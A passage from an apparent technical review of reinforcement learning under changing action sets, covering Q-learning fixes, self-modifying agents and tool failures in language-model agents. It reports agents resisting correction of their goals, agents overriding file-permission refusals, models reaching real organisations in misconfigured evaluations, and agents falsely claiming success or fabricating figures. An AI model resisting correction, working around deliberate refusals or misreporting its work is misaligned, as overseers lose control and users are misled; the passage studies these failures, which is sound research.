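| 0.8 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
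| 0.2 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 5.0 |

In the last row, "up" is permanently removed. Experience won't necessarily correct the planner's estimate. The Q-learning update uses the highest action value in the next state, and the entry for "up" is about 7.6. If the software blocks "up", the agent never tries it again, so that entry never changes. The agent keeps going to room 2 because every visit updates the value of "go" towards the same overestimate. If "up" instead stayed in the action set but did nothing, like a command to a seized wheel, failed attempts would gradually lower its value.

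The correction is to take the maximum only over $A'$, the set of actions available in the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{b \in A'} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

The agent's log then has to include the available actions at each step as well as the action taken.

### Actions that come and go

Boutilier and colleagues designed this update for actions whose availability varies at random, such as adverts whose budgets run out. In their model, the set of available actions is redrawn at random on each visit to a state, and the agent sees the set before it chooses. A designer could add the available set to the state, but with 21 actions each state would have up to 2.1 million versions, one for each possible set.

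This turns out to be unnecessary, because the value of taking an available action doesn't depend on what else was available. The agent only needs a ranking of the actions in each state, and it takes the highest-ranked one that is available. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 8 and 2, and are independently available with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The value of the state is then

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 8 + 0.25 \times 2 = 7.5$$

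A planner that ignored availability would put it at 10.

An agent with a misfiring motor has a harder problem because it must send a command without knowing whether it will work. If the agent in this example couldn't see which actions were available, and received no reward for choosing an unavailable one, its best strategy would be to always choose the first action, for an average reward of 5.

The corrected Q-learning converges to the optimal values under the usual conditions when the values are stored in a table. Boutilier and colleagues also tested planning on a road map of the San Francisco Bay Area, where a bridge was open with probability $p$ and every other road with probability 0.5. Under a policy that accounted for closures, travel times rose only gradually as the bridge became less reliable.

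The traveller in this test could also wait at a junction for a road to open. Waiting is reasonable if roads reopen at random from one moment to the next, but not if a bridge is shut for a month. The model also does not account for earlier closures the traveller has seen. It therefore suits fluctuating advert budgets better than lasting actuator faults.

The corrected update can fail when the agent uses a neural network or another approximation instead of a table. *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two states and two actions, "left" and "right". All rewards are 0 and there is no discounting, so every true value is 0. The agent's estimate for each action must be twice as large in the second state as in the first.

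Suppose the estimates in the first state start at −2 for "left" and −5 for "right". The agent moves right into the second state, where "left" is unavailable. The target is now the value of "right" there, which is −10, so the update lowers the first state's estimate for "right" below −5. That also lowers the next target, and repeated updates on this transition send the estimate towards minus infinity. Ordinary Q-learning ignores that "left" is unavailable, so its target is −4 and its estimate settles at −4, which is also wrong.

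The example shows that the convergence proof for tables doesn't extend to approximations, although it depends on repeating a single transition, and ordinary Q-learning can diverge in other cases. The paper's alternative is a policy-gradient method that assigns probabilities only to the available actions. Under standard conditions on the policy and the step sizes, it converges to a policy that no small adjustment would improve.

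The team compared the methods on road routing, a maze with a robot that has 16 unreliable actuators, and a simulated shop with 100 products. Each action was available 80 per cent of the time. On the roads, where a lookup table was enough, the corrected Q-learning did about as well as the policy-gradient method. In the maze it eventually caught up, but its results varied more between runs. In the shop it stopped improving while its policy was still worse than the policy-gradient method's.

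### Recognising an action from recordings

In all of these tests, the agent could eventually try every action many times. Jain, Szot and Lim (2020), in *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether an agent can use a new action well the first time. They give their agent recordings of each action, made outside the task, so that it can learn about the action before using it.

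Their main test is a puzzle in which the agent places tools such as ramps and trampolines to guide a ball to a goal. There are 2,111 tools. Before the agent uses a tool, a script launches a test ball at it from many directions and records 1,024 of its paths. One network compresses these recordings into a list of numbers, $c_i$. The policy then uses another network, $f$, to score every available tool in state $s$:

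$$\pi(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{f(c_i,\, s)}}{\sum_j e^{f(c_j,\, s)}}$$

The same network scores every tool, so the number of tools can change. In each training episode, the agent gets a random subset of the training tools and earns a bonus for varying its choices. Without these measures, it tends to rely on a few tools and does worse with new ones.

This method beat the alternatives on unseen actions in six tasks, including stacking unfamiliar shapes and recommending new products. One alternative, which picked a point and took the nearest action much as LAICA does, did worse even with the training actions. Jain and colleagues suggest that actions can be close together in the space without being equally useful for the task. LAICA might avoid some of this problem because it learns its map from points to actions.

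Performance declined gradually as the test tools became less like the training tools. In the hardest test, the agent trained on tool classes such as ramps, trampolines and cannons, then had to use fans, conveyor belts and funnels. Its performance dropped more from training to test than in the easier tests, but it still solved a reasonable share of the puzzles. Its mistakes included misjudging which way a conveyor belt moves.

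In one puzzle, a policy trained from scratch on the new tools needed about 3 million steps to match what this agent achieved with no further training. A conventional policy with a new final layer needed over a million. These figures exclude the recordings, about 7,000 ball positions per tool, but a script can make them, and the same recordings work for all 12 types of puzzle.

### Learning new actions in context

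Without recordings, an agent has to learn about new actions by trying them, but it may not have to retrain. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues, 2023) uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that learns from the history in its input while its weights stay fixed. The method builds on Algorithm Distillation, which trains a transformer to predict each next action in records of another algorithm's learning. This teaches the transformer to improve with experience as that algorithm did.

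The earlier method ties each output to one action, so its performance fell when the researchers merely reordered the actions. Their version, Headless-AD, gives each action a code made of random numbers and generates new codes at every training step. The transformer receives the codes of all available actions and outputs a list of numbers, and the program takes the action whose code is most similar to that list. The codes contain no information about the actions, so the transformer, like the navigation agent that Zeng and colleagues built, can learn what an action does only from its results.

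Headless-AD trained on bandits with 4 to 20 arms and then worked on bandits with up to 50. It matched or beat Thompson sampling, the standard bandit algorithm that had produced its training data. In a grid world, it trained with 50 actions, and its success rate stayed about the same on 75 unseen actions and on all 125 together.

These results are impressive for a network whose weights never changed after training, but the method still needs to try each action. With 50 arms and 300 pulls, each arm gets six pulls on average. The designer also has to choose a maximum number of actions in advance, because the codes are mutually perpendicular lists of $n$ numbers, and there can be at most $n$ of these.

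The unseen grid actions were also only partly new, because they combined the same steps as the old ones. Every action was a sequence of three steps, each of which was up, down, left, right or no movement.

### An action with no precedent

The delivery robot's gripper is a harder case because closing it doesn't move the robot, whereas every old command except "halt" does.

If the robot's state doesn't record whether it is holding a parcel, LAICA can't distinguish "close gripper" from "halt". Even if it does, the two commands differ only when the robot is next to a parcel. If random movement brings it there 1 per cent of the time, the two commands have the same effect in the other 99 per cent of the adaptation data. LAICA might still place the gripper command far from all the others, but then $\beta$ would not have been trained to pick points in that region, and nothing would lead it to start.

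The bound on lost performance doesn't help either. Next to a parcel, closing the gripper and halting always lead to different states, so the difference in their effects is 2. If "halt" is the nearest substitute for a robot without a gripper, the bound is at least 180 when $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, although the largest possible loss is 20. Chandak and colleagues don't expect LAICA to work well when new actions are unrelated to old ones, as with completely new product categories.

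Recordings of a gripper made near objects would show that it picks things up. But the scoring network would have learned only from actions that never pick anything up, so its score for the gripper would be little better than a guess. The test with unfamiliar tool classes doesn't show otherwise, because fans and conveyor belts affect a ball's path, just as ramps and cannons do.

Headless-AD doesn't assume that new actions resemble old ones, but it must still learn that the gripper is useful. On a map with 100 tiles, one parcel and five commands, a robot acting at random closes the gripper on the right tile about once in 500 steps. If the reward comes only on delivery, the robot must also carry the parcel to its destination without letting go.

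In each case, the robot lacks information about when to use the gripper, and a person can often supply it. Mandel and colleagues (2017) designed a system that asks people for new actions in the states where one seems most likely to help, so each new action comes with a state in which to try it. A technician could also demonstrate one complete delivery or add a small reward for gripping a parcel, and software tools often come with written instructions. These approaches all assume that someone has already decided the gripper is worth having.

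## Whether an agent should accept a change to its own actuators

By a simple argument, the delivery robot should always take the gripper. It can leave the gripper unused, so every policy it could follow before is still open to it. If $\Pi_{\text{old}}$ is the set of policies without the gripper and $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ the set with it, then $\Pi_{\text{new}}$ contains a copy of everything in $\Pi_{\text{old}}$, and

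$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{new}}} v^{\pi} \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{old}}} v^{\pi}$$

where $v^{\pi}$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$. By the same reasoning, losing an action can never help.

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best policies in two MDPs that differ only in the gripper. To conclude that the robot should accept the gripper, one also has to assume that it can ignore the gripper without losing reward, that it knows what the gripper does or can learn this safely, that nobody else reacts to the gripper, and that its learning algorithm finds the best policy.

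### Costs of an action the agent could ignore

If carrying a gripper's weight drains enough battery to lose a delivery robot one delivery a day, and using the gripper adds only one delivery every two days, the robot is better off without it. Bolting on the gripper changes what every old command does, so the old policies yield less reward than before. A gripper that the robot could leave at the depot would avoid this problem.

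Learning to use the gripper may also be risky. Suppose the robot needs ten trials, and each has a 2 per cent chance of permanently jamming the robot's wheels. The robot then has an 18 per cent chance of losing all its future deliveries, so the gripper has to make those deliveries at least 22 per cent more valuable to be worth the risk. A robot that already knew how to use the gripper would not face this risk.

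Other people's reactions to an extra action can leave an agent worse off even if it never uses that action. A building manager might let delivery robots into the lift only if they have nothing to press the buttons with. Miles models Parfit's hitchhiker, a related puzzle from decision theory. A driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert and rescues her only if he expects her to pay him once they reach the city. His prediction is 98 per cent accurate. Rescue is worth 1,000,000 to her and paying costs her 20.

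A hitchhiker who will pay gets an average of 0.98 × 999,980, or about 980,000, while one who won't pay gets 0.02 × 1,000,000, or 20,000. If she had no way to avoid paying, she would average the higher figure. Having the option not to pay leaves her much worse off if she decides only in the city, where paying gains her nothing. The option does no harm if she can commit to a whole policy in advance, unless the driver refuses everyone who *could* leave without paying.

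### Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates

The remaining assumption is that the learner finds the best policy. It can fail even when the extra actions are completely harmless.

Suppose several actions are all worth exactly 0, and the robot's estimate of each is correct on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will usually belong to an action the robot has overrated. With two actions the highest estimate averages 0.56, and with ten it averages 1.54. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis, where a firm that always picks the project with the highest estimated value should expect that project to be worth less than estimated.

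Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves that the chosen action's estimated value is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The chosen action's estimate is at least as high as the truly best action's estimate. The best action's estimate is correct on average, and its true value is at least as high as the chosen action's true value.

If every action in a room earns 0, the robot's choice among them doesn't affect its reward. But overestimating those actions can harm the robot when it decides whether to enter the room. Suppose it could instead take a corridor that certainly earns 1. It will enter the room if its highest estimate for an action there is above 1, and it will earn 0.

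| Actions in the room | Average of the highest estimate | Chance of entering the room | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 29% | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 58% | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% | 0.18 |

The best policy earns a reward of 1 in every row, which is consistent with the inequality, but the robot's actual reward falls by more than three quarters as the number of useless actions in the room increases.

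This example is close to the worst case, because the actions in the room are all equally good. The bias shrinks when one action is clearly better than the others. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) confirms this for Q-learning by varying the gap between two rewards. The bias also shrinks with experience, but a newly added action has the least data. If the robot had 100 times as much data on each action, the standard deviation would be 0.1, the highest of ten estimates would average 0.15, and the robot would almost never enter the room.

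Q-learning is especially prone to overestimation because its target contains a maximum over estimated values. An overestimate in one state raises the target for the state before it, so the error spreads backwards. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, show that estimation errors from any source can cause overestimation, including errors that arise because the environment has changed. They point out that overestimating all values by the same amount doesn't harm the policy, since the ranking of actions stays the same, but overestimating some states more than others does.

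According to *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021), when states have different action sets, such as different numbers of actions, an agent that explores using its own estimates tends to favour the most overrated actions and learns more slowly.

The effect on behaviour can last for some time. A well-known textbook example resembles the corridor and the room, except that the room's actions lose a little on average. In *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022), after 500 episodes Q-learning still entered the room nearly twice as often as it should have. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, on Atari games. Its value estimates ended up consistently too high in the six games they illustrate. In two of these, the estimates were extremely high, and the agent's scores dropped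 when the overestimation began.

Their remedy, *Double Q-learning*, keeps two sets of estimates, one to choose the best next action and the other to evaluate it. If the errors in the two sets are independent, an action that the first set overrates is no more likely than any other to be overrated by the second. The adapted version gave more accurate values and higher scores on several games.

However, Double Q-learning can underestimate values. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, tested it and Q-learning on bandits whose arms all had an average reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. After 10,000 updates, Q-learning's highest estimate was above the true value and Double Q-learning's was below it. Both errors grew as the number of arms rose from 20 to 80.

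They propose a compromise in which one set of estimates picks the $K$ best actions and the other supplies the highest value among those. With $K = 1$ this is Double Q-learning, and with $K$ equal to the number of actions it behaves like ordinary Q-learning. At some $K$ in between, the two biases should cancel, but the designer has to find that $K$, and it presumably changes when the action set does.

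### Trying the change on a copy

Better estimates don't help an agent that can't undo a modification after trying it. Miles proposes having a copy of the agent try the modification first.

In his model, an agent consists of a learning rule, a set of actions and a set of sensors. At each step, the transition function takes the state, the agents and their chosen actions, and returns a new state and a new list of agents. The environment can therefore add an action, remove a sensor, raise an agent's exploration rate or delete the agent. This also answers his objection about the robot that picks up a hammer.

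His algorithm, *just-copy-it*, runs ordinary Q-learning until a sensor reports that some action would modify the agent. It then does the following:

1. It creates a copy that uses plain Q-learning and can't make copies of its own. The copy undergoes the modification.
2. The original waits for 1,000 steps and records the copy's rewards.
3. It deletes the copy and compares the copy's average reward with its own earlier average.
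4. If the copy did better, the original accepts the modification. Otherwise it avoids that modification from then on.

The first test was a harsher version of the whisky gridworld. The agent earns 1 each time it reaches the goal, then returns to the start. Drinking the whisky earns nothing and permanently sets the exploration rate to 0.9, whereas in the original the effect wore off at the end of the episode. Ordinary Q-learning couldn't avoid this whisky, because an agent learns what it does only by drinking it, and the effect can't be undone. The copying agent earned almost nothing while it watched its copy, then did well.

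In one run, though, the agent drank the whisky because its copy had happened to earn more after drinking. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, since the agent chose the higher of two noisy averages. Suppose that a harmful change cuts the average number of deliveries per trial from ten to five, and that the counts vary like those of independent random events. The copy with the change will still make more deliveries than the original in about 7 per cent of trials. An agent offered ten such changes, each tested separately, has a better than even chance of accepting at least one. Trials four times as long would reduce the error rate to about 0.4 per cent per change, but the agent would be idle for four times as long.

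Miles then added "java", which sets the exploration rate back to 0.05. He reports that ordinary Q-learning learned to drink the java and avoid the whisky, because the whisky had left its table of values intact. This is a little surprising, because Q-learning's values normally don't account for the agent's own random moves. The agent may not have needed to learn either behaviour, since a drunk agent wanders until it reaches the java, and a sober one mostly keeps to its usual route.

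A third item, "soap", erased the table. Ordinary Q-learning couldn't learn to avoid it, because each use wiped out what the agent had learned. The copying agent avoided soap, since only the copy lost its memory. Miles notes that this method would have failed if soap could also erase other agents' memories.

The copying agent also accepted several useful changes, including a lower exploration rate, "legs" that moved it two squares at a time and a camera that let it see further. But it consistently refused a camera that showed everything within several squares. That camera multiplied the number of situations in the table, and the copy couldn't learn values for them all within 1,000 steps. The camera might have helped in a longer trial, so a fixed trial period favours changes that improve performance quickly.

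The second environment is a simulated file system, in which the agent earns reward by sorting files while a user keeps adding, changing and deleting them. Three of the files are programs. One gives the agent a faster sorting command, another removes all its sorting commands, and the third erases its table of values. Miles compared three agents over 500,000 steps:

| Agent | Could it run programs? | Result |
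|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | No | Sorted files reasonably well with its original command |
| Ordinary Q-learning | Yes | Lost its sorting commands and ended up earning nothing |
| Copying agent | Yes, and test them on a copy | Gained the faster command and avoided the two harmful programs |

Comparing the two ordinary learners directly tests the claim that extra actions can't hurt. The second could have ignored its "execute" command without penalty, and the best policy used it once, to get the faster sorting command. But a learner that explores at random will eventually run every program it can reach, and one of those programs had irreversible effects.

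It's harder to tell how much the copying helped. Unlike the ordinary learner in the whisky grid, the copying agent could sense which squares would modify it. An agent that simply never entered those squares would have avoided the whisky and the soap without any waiting, although it would also have missed the better legs. Miles doesn't compare his agent with one like that.

These are small environments in a master's thesis, and Miles himself says the algorithm works only in ideal conditions. The agent must be able to copy itself, recognise each modification in advance through its sensors, and read the copy's reward. A software agent might be able to do all three. A robot can't duplicate its body, but a company with 50 delivery robots could test a gripper on one of them before fitting it to the rest. This would protect the other 49 from a bad modification, though the test robot could still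 drop parcels during the trial.

A change can also cause harm that appears only after the trial ends. Miles gives the example of a bomb that takes a million steps to go off. He suggests two safeguards but tested neither. The first is to keep a dormant copy of the unmodified agent and wake it if rewards later collapse. The second is to replace the fixed-length trial with one that lasts until the agent is confident of the result.

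### Judging a change by present goals

Miles's model assumes that nothing an agent does can alter the reward it receives from outside, which rules out one kind of bad modification. If a program could make the copy record a reward of 1 at every step, the copy would look very successful, and the original would run the program too.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study agents that can make such changes. In their model, each action has two parts. One part acts on the world, and the other selects the policy or the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. A utility function scores what has happened so far, much as a reward does. They distinguish three kinds of agent by how they evaluate the future:

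| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will have then | Avoids harmful changes |

Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug allowing it to set its own utility to 1 whatever happens. The hedonistic agent makes this change at once, since every future then gets a perfect score. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it assumes it will keep playing as before, so it might make the change by accident. The realistic agent predicts that it would stop trying to win, which is a loss by its current utility function, so it does not use the bug.

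If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later switches to will provably do as well as the first by the original utility function, in every situation the agent actually reaches. The designer therefore doesn't have to penalise self-modification, so the agent can make useful changes, such as rewriting its program to run faster.

The ignorant agent makes a mistake similar to Q-learning's in the original whisky gridworld. A realistic agent would foresee the random moves and walk round the flask. A gripper falls slightly outside the model, which assumes that the set of actions on the world is fixed and that a modification has no physical effects of its own. It still seems sensible for the robot to apply the same test, predicting what it would do with the gripper and judging the results by its present goals.

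That prediction is the difficult part. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what each modification will do and that it chooses perfectly. Miles's agent has to use a copy to find out what a modification will do.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop the assumption of perfect choice. Their agent may fall short of the best possible return by up to $\epsilon$, measured from the start. With utilities between 0 and 1 per step, the expected loss from step $t$ onwards can then be as large as

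$$\min\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

up to a constant factor. This is because a loss at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}$ as much at the start, so a tiny error now can include a modification that does great damage later. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the possible loss grows tenfold every 22 steps and reaches the maximum of 10 after about 66.

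Inaccurate knowledge is less dangerous in their model. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 per step, it loses at most 0.2 with the same $\gamma$, however much time passes. Both results describe the worst case and don't show that a typical agent would deteriorate. The growing loss matters only to designers who care more about the distant future than the discount factor implies. But designers often choose a discount factor for convenience, and every learning agent optimises imperfectly.

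Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect realistic agent has drawbacks. Exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run, so the agent may change itself into one that no longer explores, which would then struggle to learn what a gripper is for. It will also resist designers who try to correct a badly specified utility function, because the correction makes things worse according to its current one. It could similarly resist a technician who wants to remove the gripper. If losing an action can never help, an agent that judges the change only by its present goals has no reason to agree to it, unless those goals already depend partly on what the technician wants.

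## Tools that fail, change or appear in language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text. Before a task begins, a program adds the name, purpose and arguments of each available tool to the model's input. To use a tool, the model writes a structured call such as `get_weather(city="Leeds")`. The program runs the call and adds the result to the conversation, which the model reads before writing another call or a final answer.

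The tool call is the commanded action, and what the tool does is the executed action. The action channel includes the program that runs the call, the network, the service at the other end and any permissions in between. The action set is the list of tool descriptions, so anyone who can edit it can add or remove an action in seconds.

This makes new actions much easier for a language model to use than for a robot. Unlike the delivery robot's policy, a language model can already write any command. If an engineer adds a description of `close_gripper()` explaining that it picks up a parcel within reach, the model may use it correctly on the first attempt. The model can learn from the description when the gripper is useful, which methods based on action representations couldn't infer.

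Failures can be harder for a language-model agent to recognise than for a robot. A robot can compare its commands with the readings from its wheel sensors. Many of the agent's tools only fetch information, so the result is both the effect of the action and the only evidence that it worked. A failed call may return an error message, nothing at all, or a plausible wrong answer.

### Errors and missing tools

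*Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (Treviño, Contant and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models depend on their tools by giving them the same 575 requests with and without tools. GPT-4o completed 68 per cent with tools and 29 per cent without, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 67 and 10 per cent. GPT-4o also graded the answers and might have accepted some fluent guesses, so its score without tools may be too high.

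They then removed a necessary tool for each request, left the other tools in place, and asked each model whether it had the right tools. Claude recognised the problem in 70 per cent of cases and GPT-4o in 6 per cent, but Claude completed slightly fewer of the requests, 25 per cent compared with 28. An agent that recognises that a tool is missing may still be unable to complete the request, but it can tell the user instead of making up an answer. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

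In more recent tests, agents rarely overlooked an explicit error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families on 24 multi-step tasks. Each of the 1,920 trials contained at most one injected fault. When a tool returned an error, the agent treated it as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials.

Timeouts and renamed parameters did little lasting damage, but missing tools did much more. Agents that lost a tool reached the same final state as in a fault-free run 39.9 per cent of the time, whereas two fault-free runs of the same task agreed 63.3 per cent of the time. Repeated failures are also worse than single ones. In *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), randomly rejecting 10 per cent of tool calls noticeably lowered performance at every level of difficulty.

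Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, sort errors by how the agent should respond. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary outage, correct the call after a rejected argument, and stop and tell the user after a refusal of permission. They tested six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. After a temporary error, five of the six repeated the call in at most 37 per cent of cases, and one of those five never did.

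*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retrying from replanning. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks, each run once with working tools and once with each of four kinds of fault. In three quarters of the tasks, the agent can get around a broken tool by using others. In the rest, it should stop if the fault is permanent.

The table gives success rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of nine models tested. The second column of results is for a prompt that warned of tool failures and outlined how to recover from them. A silent fault returns a wrong result in the correct format.

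| Fault in ToolMaze | Standard prompt | Prompt with warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | – |
| Error, first call only | 49% | 75.5% |
| Error, every call | 27% | 39.5% |
| Silent fault, first call only | 5.75% | 27.75% |
| Silent fault, every call | 6% | 25.25% |

With the warning, Claude recovered from temporary errors and performed almost as well as it did without them. It evidently knew how to retry but often didn't unless prompted. Permanent errors were still difficult with the warning, because Claude had to find another way to complete the task or recognise that there was none.

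Retry and fallback rules can also come from the program that runs the tool calls. After a call fails, Woo and colleagues' program adds a user message that identifies the call, repeats the error and gives one sentence of advice, for example that the same call should succeed if repeated. On ToolMaze's explicit errors, these messages raised the success rate by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. They had no measurable effect on Kraishan's tasks. Because the advice includes the right action, the gain doesn't show that the models became better at diagnosing errors. The program also has to infer the type of error from its wording, and models did even better when a program had the exact type.

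Automatic retries can do harm because, after a timeout, the agent doesn't know whether the call went through. A controller faces a similar problem when its link sends no acknowledgements. Repeating a search is harmless, but an agent that retries a payment may pay someone twice. The usual protection is to give each request a unique number and reuse it in any retry, so that the service can ignore the repeat.

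In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four models on 30 tasks with real files, databases and access permissions. They recorded 2,100 runs with nine types of fault. When the operating system refused access to a file, the agents found the right answer in only 6.6 per cent of runs and usually reported that the data were unavailable.

The standard tests prevented agents from changing file permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers after a refusal rose from 9.7 to 81.9 per cent. They count this as recovery, which is reasonable if the permission was wrong by accident. But a refusal may also be deliberate, as when the safety program stops the delivery robot near the stairs, and an agent that works around every refusal will override the deliberate ones too. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that models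 in misconfigured evaluations had reached real organisations, which the tests' designers had not intended.

An agent that cannot complete a task should at least report the failure accurately. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks with prewritten tool results, and people checked the 3,600 responses. Under the basic prompt, 22.8 per cent of responses falsely claimed success. An instruction to be transparent reduced this to 9.3 per cent, and a structured "evidence contract" to 0.8 per cent.

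### A silent failure in a three-call task

Suppose a manager asks an agent to add up the revenue in a sales file and email the total to the finance team. The true total is 48,750, but the tool that reads the file returns only half of the rows. The figures come from a run described by Kaynar and colleagues, and the email step is invented.

| Call | Result | Effect of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the sales file | Half of the rows, with no error message | Revenue of 16,750 is missing |
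| 2. Add up the rows with a calculator | 32,000 | The sum is correct for the rows supplied |
| 3. Email the total to the finance team | "Sent" | The team receives a figure that is 34 per cent too low |

Every call seems to succeed, and the agent's arithmetic is correct. Two obvious checks would also pass. The figure of 32,000 appears in a tool's output, so the agent hasn't invented it, and adding up the same rows again gives the same total.

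The agent needs evidence that doesn't depend on the faulty read. It could make a fourth call to count the lines in the file and compare the count with the number of rows it received. If a wrong report is as bad as making 200 extra calls, the count is worth making whenever more than one read in 200 is incomplete. The same reasoning applies to the test pushes at the loading dock, although counting lines is usually much easier and safer.

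Kaynar and colleagues found that incomplete data led to false answers more often than any other fault. They call an answer fabricated if the agent asserts a wrong or unsupported value, even if it did so in good faith. The table shows some of their results, averaged over the four models.

| Fault | Correct answer | Fabricated answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
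| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission refused | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

The 38.3 per cent figure probably understates the problem, because the fault changed nothing in more than a quarter of the runs where it fired. In some of those runs, the tool was returning only a single row anyway.

A separate experiment by Kaynar and colleagues gives better evidence that the content of a tool's result matters. They kept the tool and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2 per cent of runs after misleading partial data and in 16.0 per cent after a plain refusal. The evidence is weaker for their broader claim that the type of fault determines the failure more than the model does. The type of fault explains about 6 per cent of the variation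 in fabrication and the model about 4 per cent, so most of the variation comes from something else.

Kraishan tested silent faults by changing a returned value while keeping its format, for example by raising or lowering a number by 20 to 60 per cent. Agents treated the result as a problem in 58.8 per cent of these trials, but they also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of trials in which the call had worked. If they raise false alarms just as often when there is a real fault, they detected the fault itself in only about 44 per cent of trials with a fault.

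These misses add up over long tasks. If 2 per cent of calls return a wrong value and the agent misses 41 per cent of those, about 2.4 per cent of three-call tasks and 15 per cent of 20-call tasks contain an unnoticed error.

### Ways of checking results

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful, but the results are mixed. Kraishan added a line asking two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check after every call whether the result was as expected. Detection of silent faults hardly changed, from 60.6 to 59.6 per cent. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to state a value that they hadn't obtained from a tool. This lowered fabrication overall from 17.3 to 13.7 per cent. It didn't help with incomplete data, where an agent that reports the sum of half the rows is already following the instruction, as far as it can tell.

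The ToolMaze warning worked better, though it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success on silent faults only from about 6 per cent to between 25 and 28. Perhaps it worked better because it included a notice that tools might fail and advice on what to do next, whereas Kraishan's line was only an instruction to check. Some of ToolMaze's wrong values are also obviously impossible, such as a negative number of items in stock, which makes them much easier to notice than a missing row.

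It is unclear whether more reasoning helps. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent. But Kraishan found that reasoning models reported faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. Kraishan measured detection from what the agent wrote after each result, so a model that noticed a fault without mentioning it counted as having missed it. That might explain part of the difference.

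A second system can also check the agent. Kaynar and colleagues used a stronger model to watch for trouble after an error, and code to check the final answer. The code looked for the answer's main values in the tool outputs and recalculated sums and averages from the retrieved rows. If a check failed, the agent could revise its answer once. Correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent, and fabrication fell from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent. Some of this improvement may come from the stronger model's advice.

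The monitor helped much less with incomplete data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent. In 224 of these 324 runs, the monitor never acted because there was no error to trigger it. As in the sales example, the answer also matched the rows the agent had received.

A check designed for a particular tool can do better because it uses facts about what a correct result looks like. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tests this on 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent faults. Its program attaches a note to a suspicious result, naming the rule the result breaks and the tools that could help. Woo and colleagues report that this raised the success rate across four models from 10.9 to 28.1 per cent.

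*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) considers a service that counts the samples meeting two conditions. The documentation gives one filter a slightly wrong name, so the service ignores that filter and returns a count for the other condition alone. The paper's program checks properties that must hold if the service is working. For example, a request may use only parameters that the documentation lists.

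Agents often gave a number despite a warning from this program. When the prompt allowed them to answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1 to 18.2 per cent. A user who gets that answer still doesn't have the right count, but knows that the agent couldn't determine it.

### Training with injected failures

Training with simulated faults works for tool errors as well as for damaged robots. *PALADIN* (2025) trains language models on recorded tasks with inserted tool failures, so that the models learn to recover. Kraishan reports that this training raised the recovery rate from 23.75 to 89.86 per cent. The inserted failures are execution errors, so we can probably infer little from this result about wrong values that arrive without an error.

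*AgentRobustBench* (2026) uses domain randomization, a technique from robotics that varies the training conditions widely in the hope of covering those the agent will meet later. It trains agents on noisy text, misleading tool descriptions, irrelevant extra tools and temporary errors. It classes the temporary errors as disturbances to the transition function, which applies the folding argument to software.

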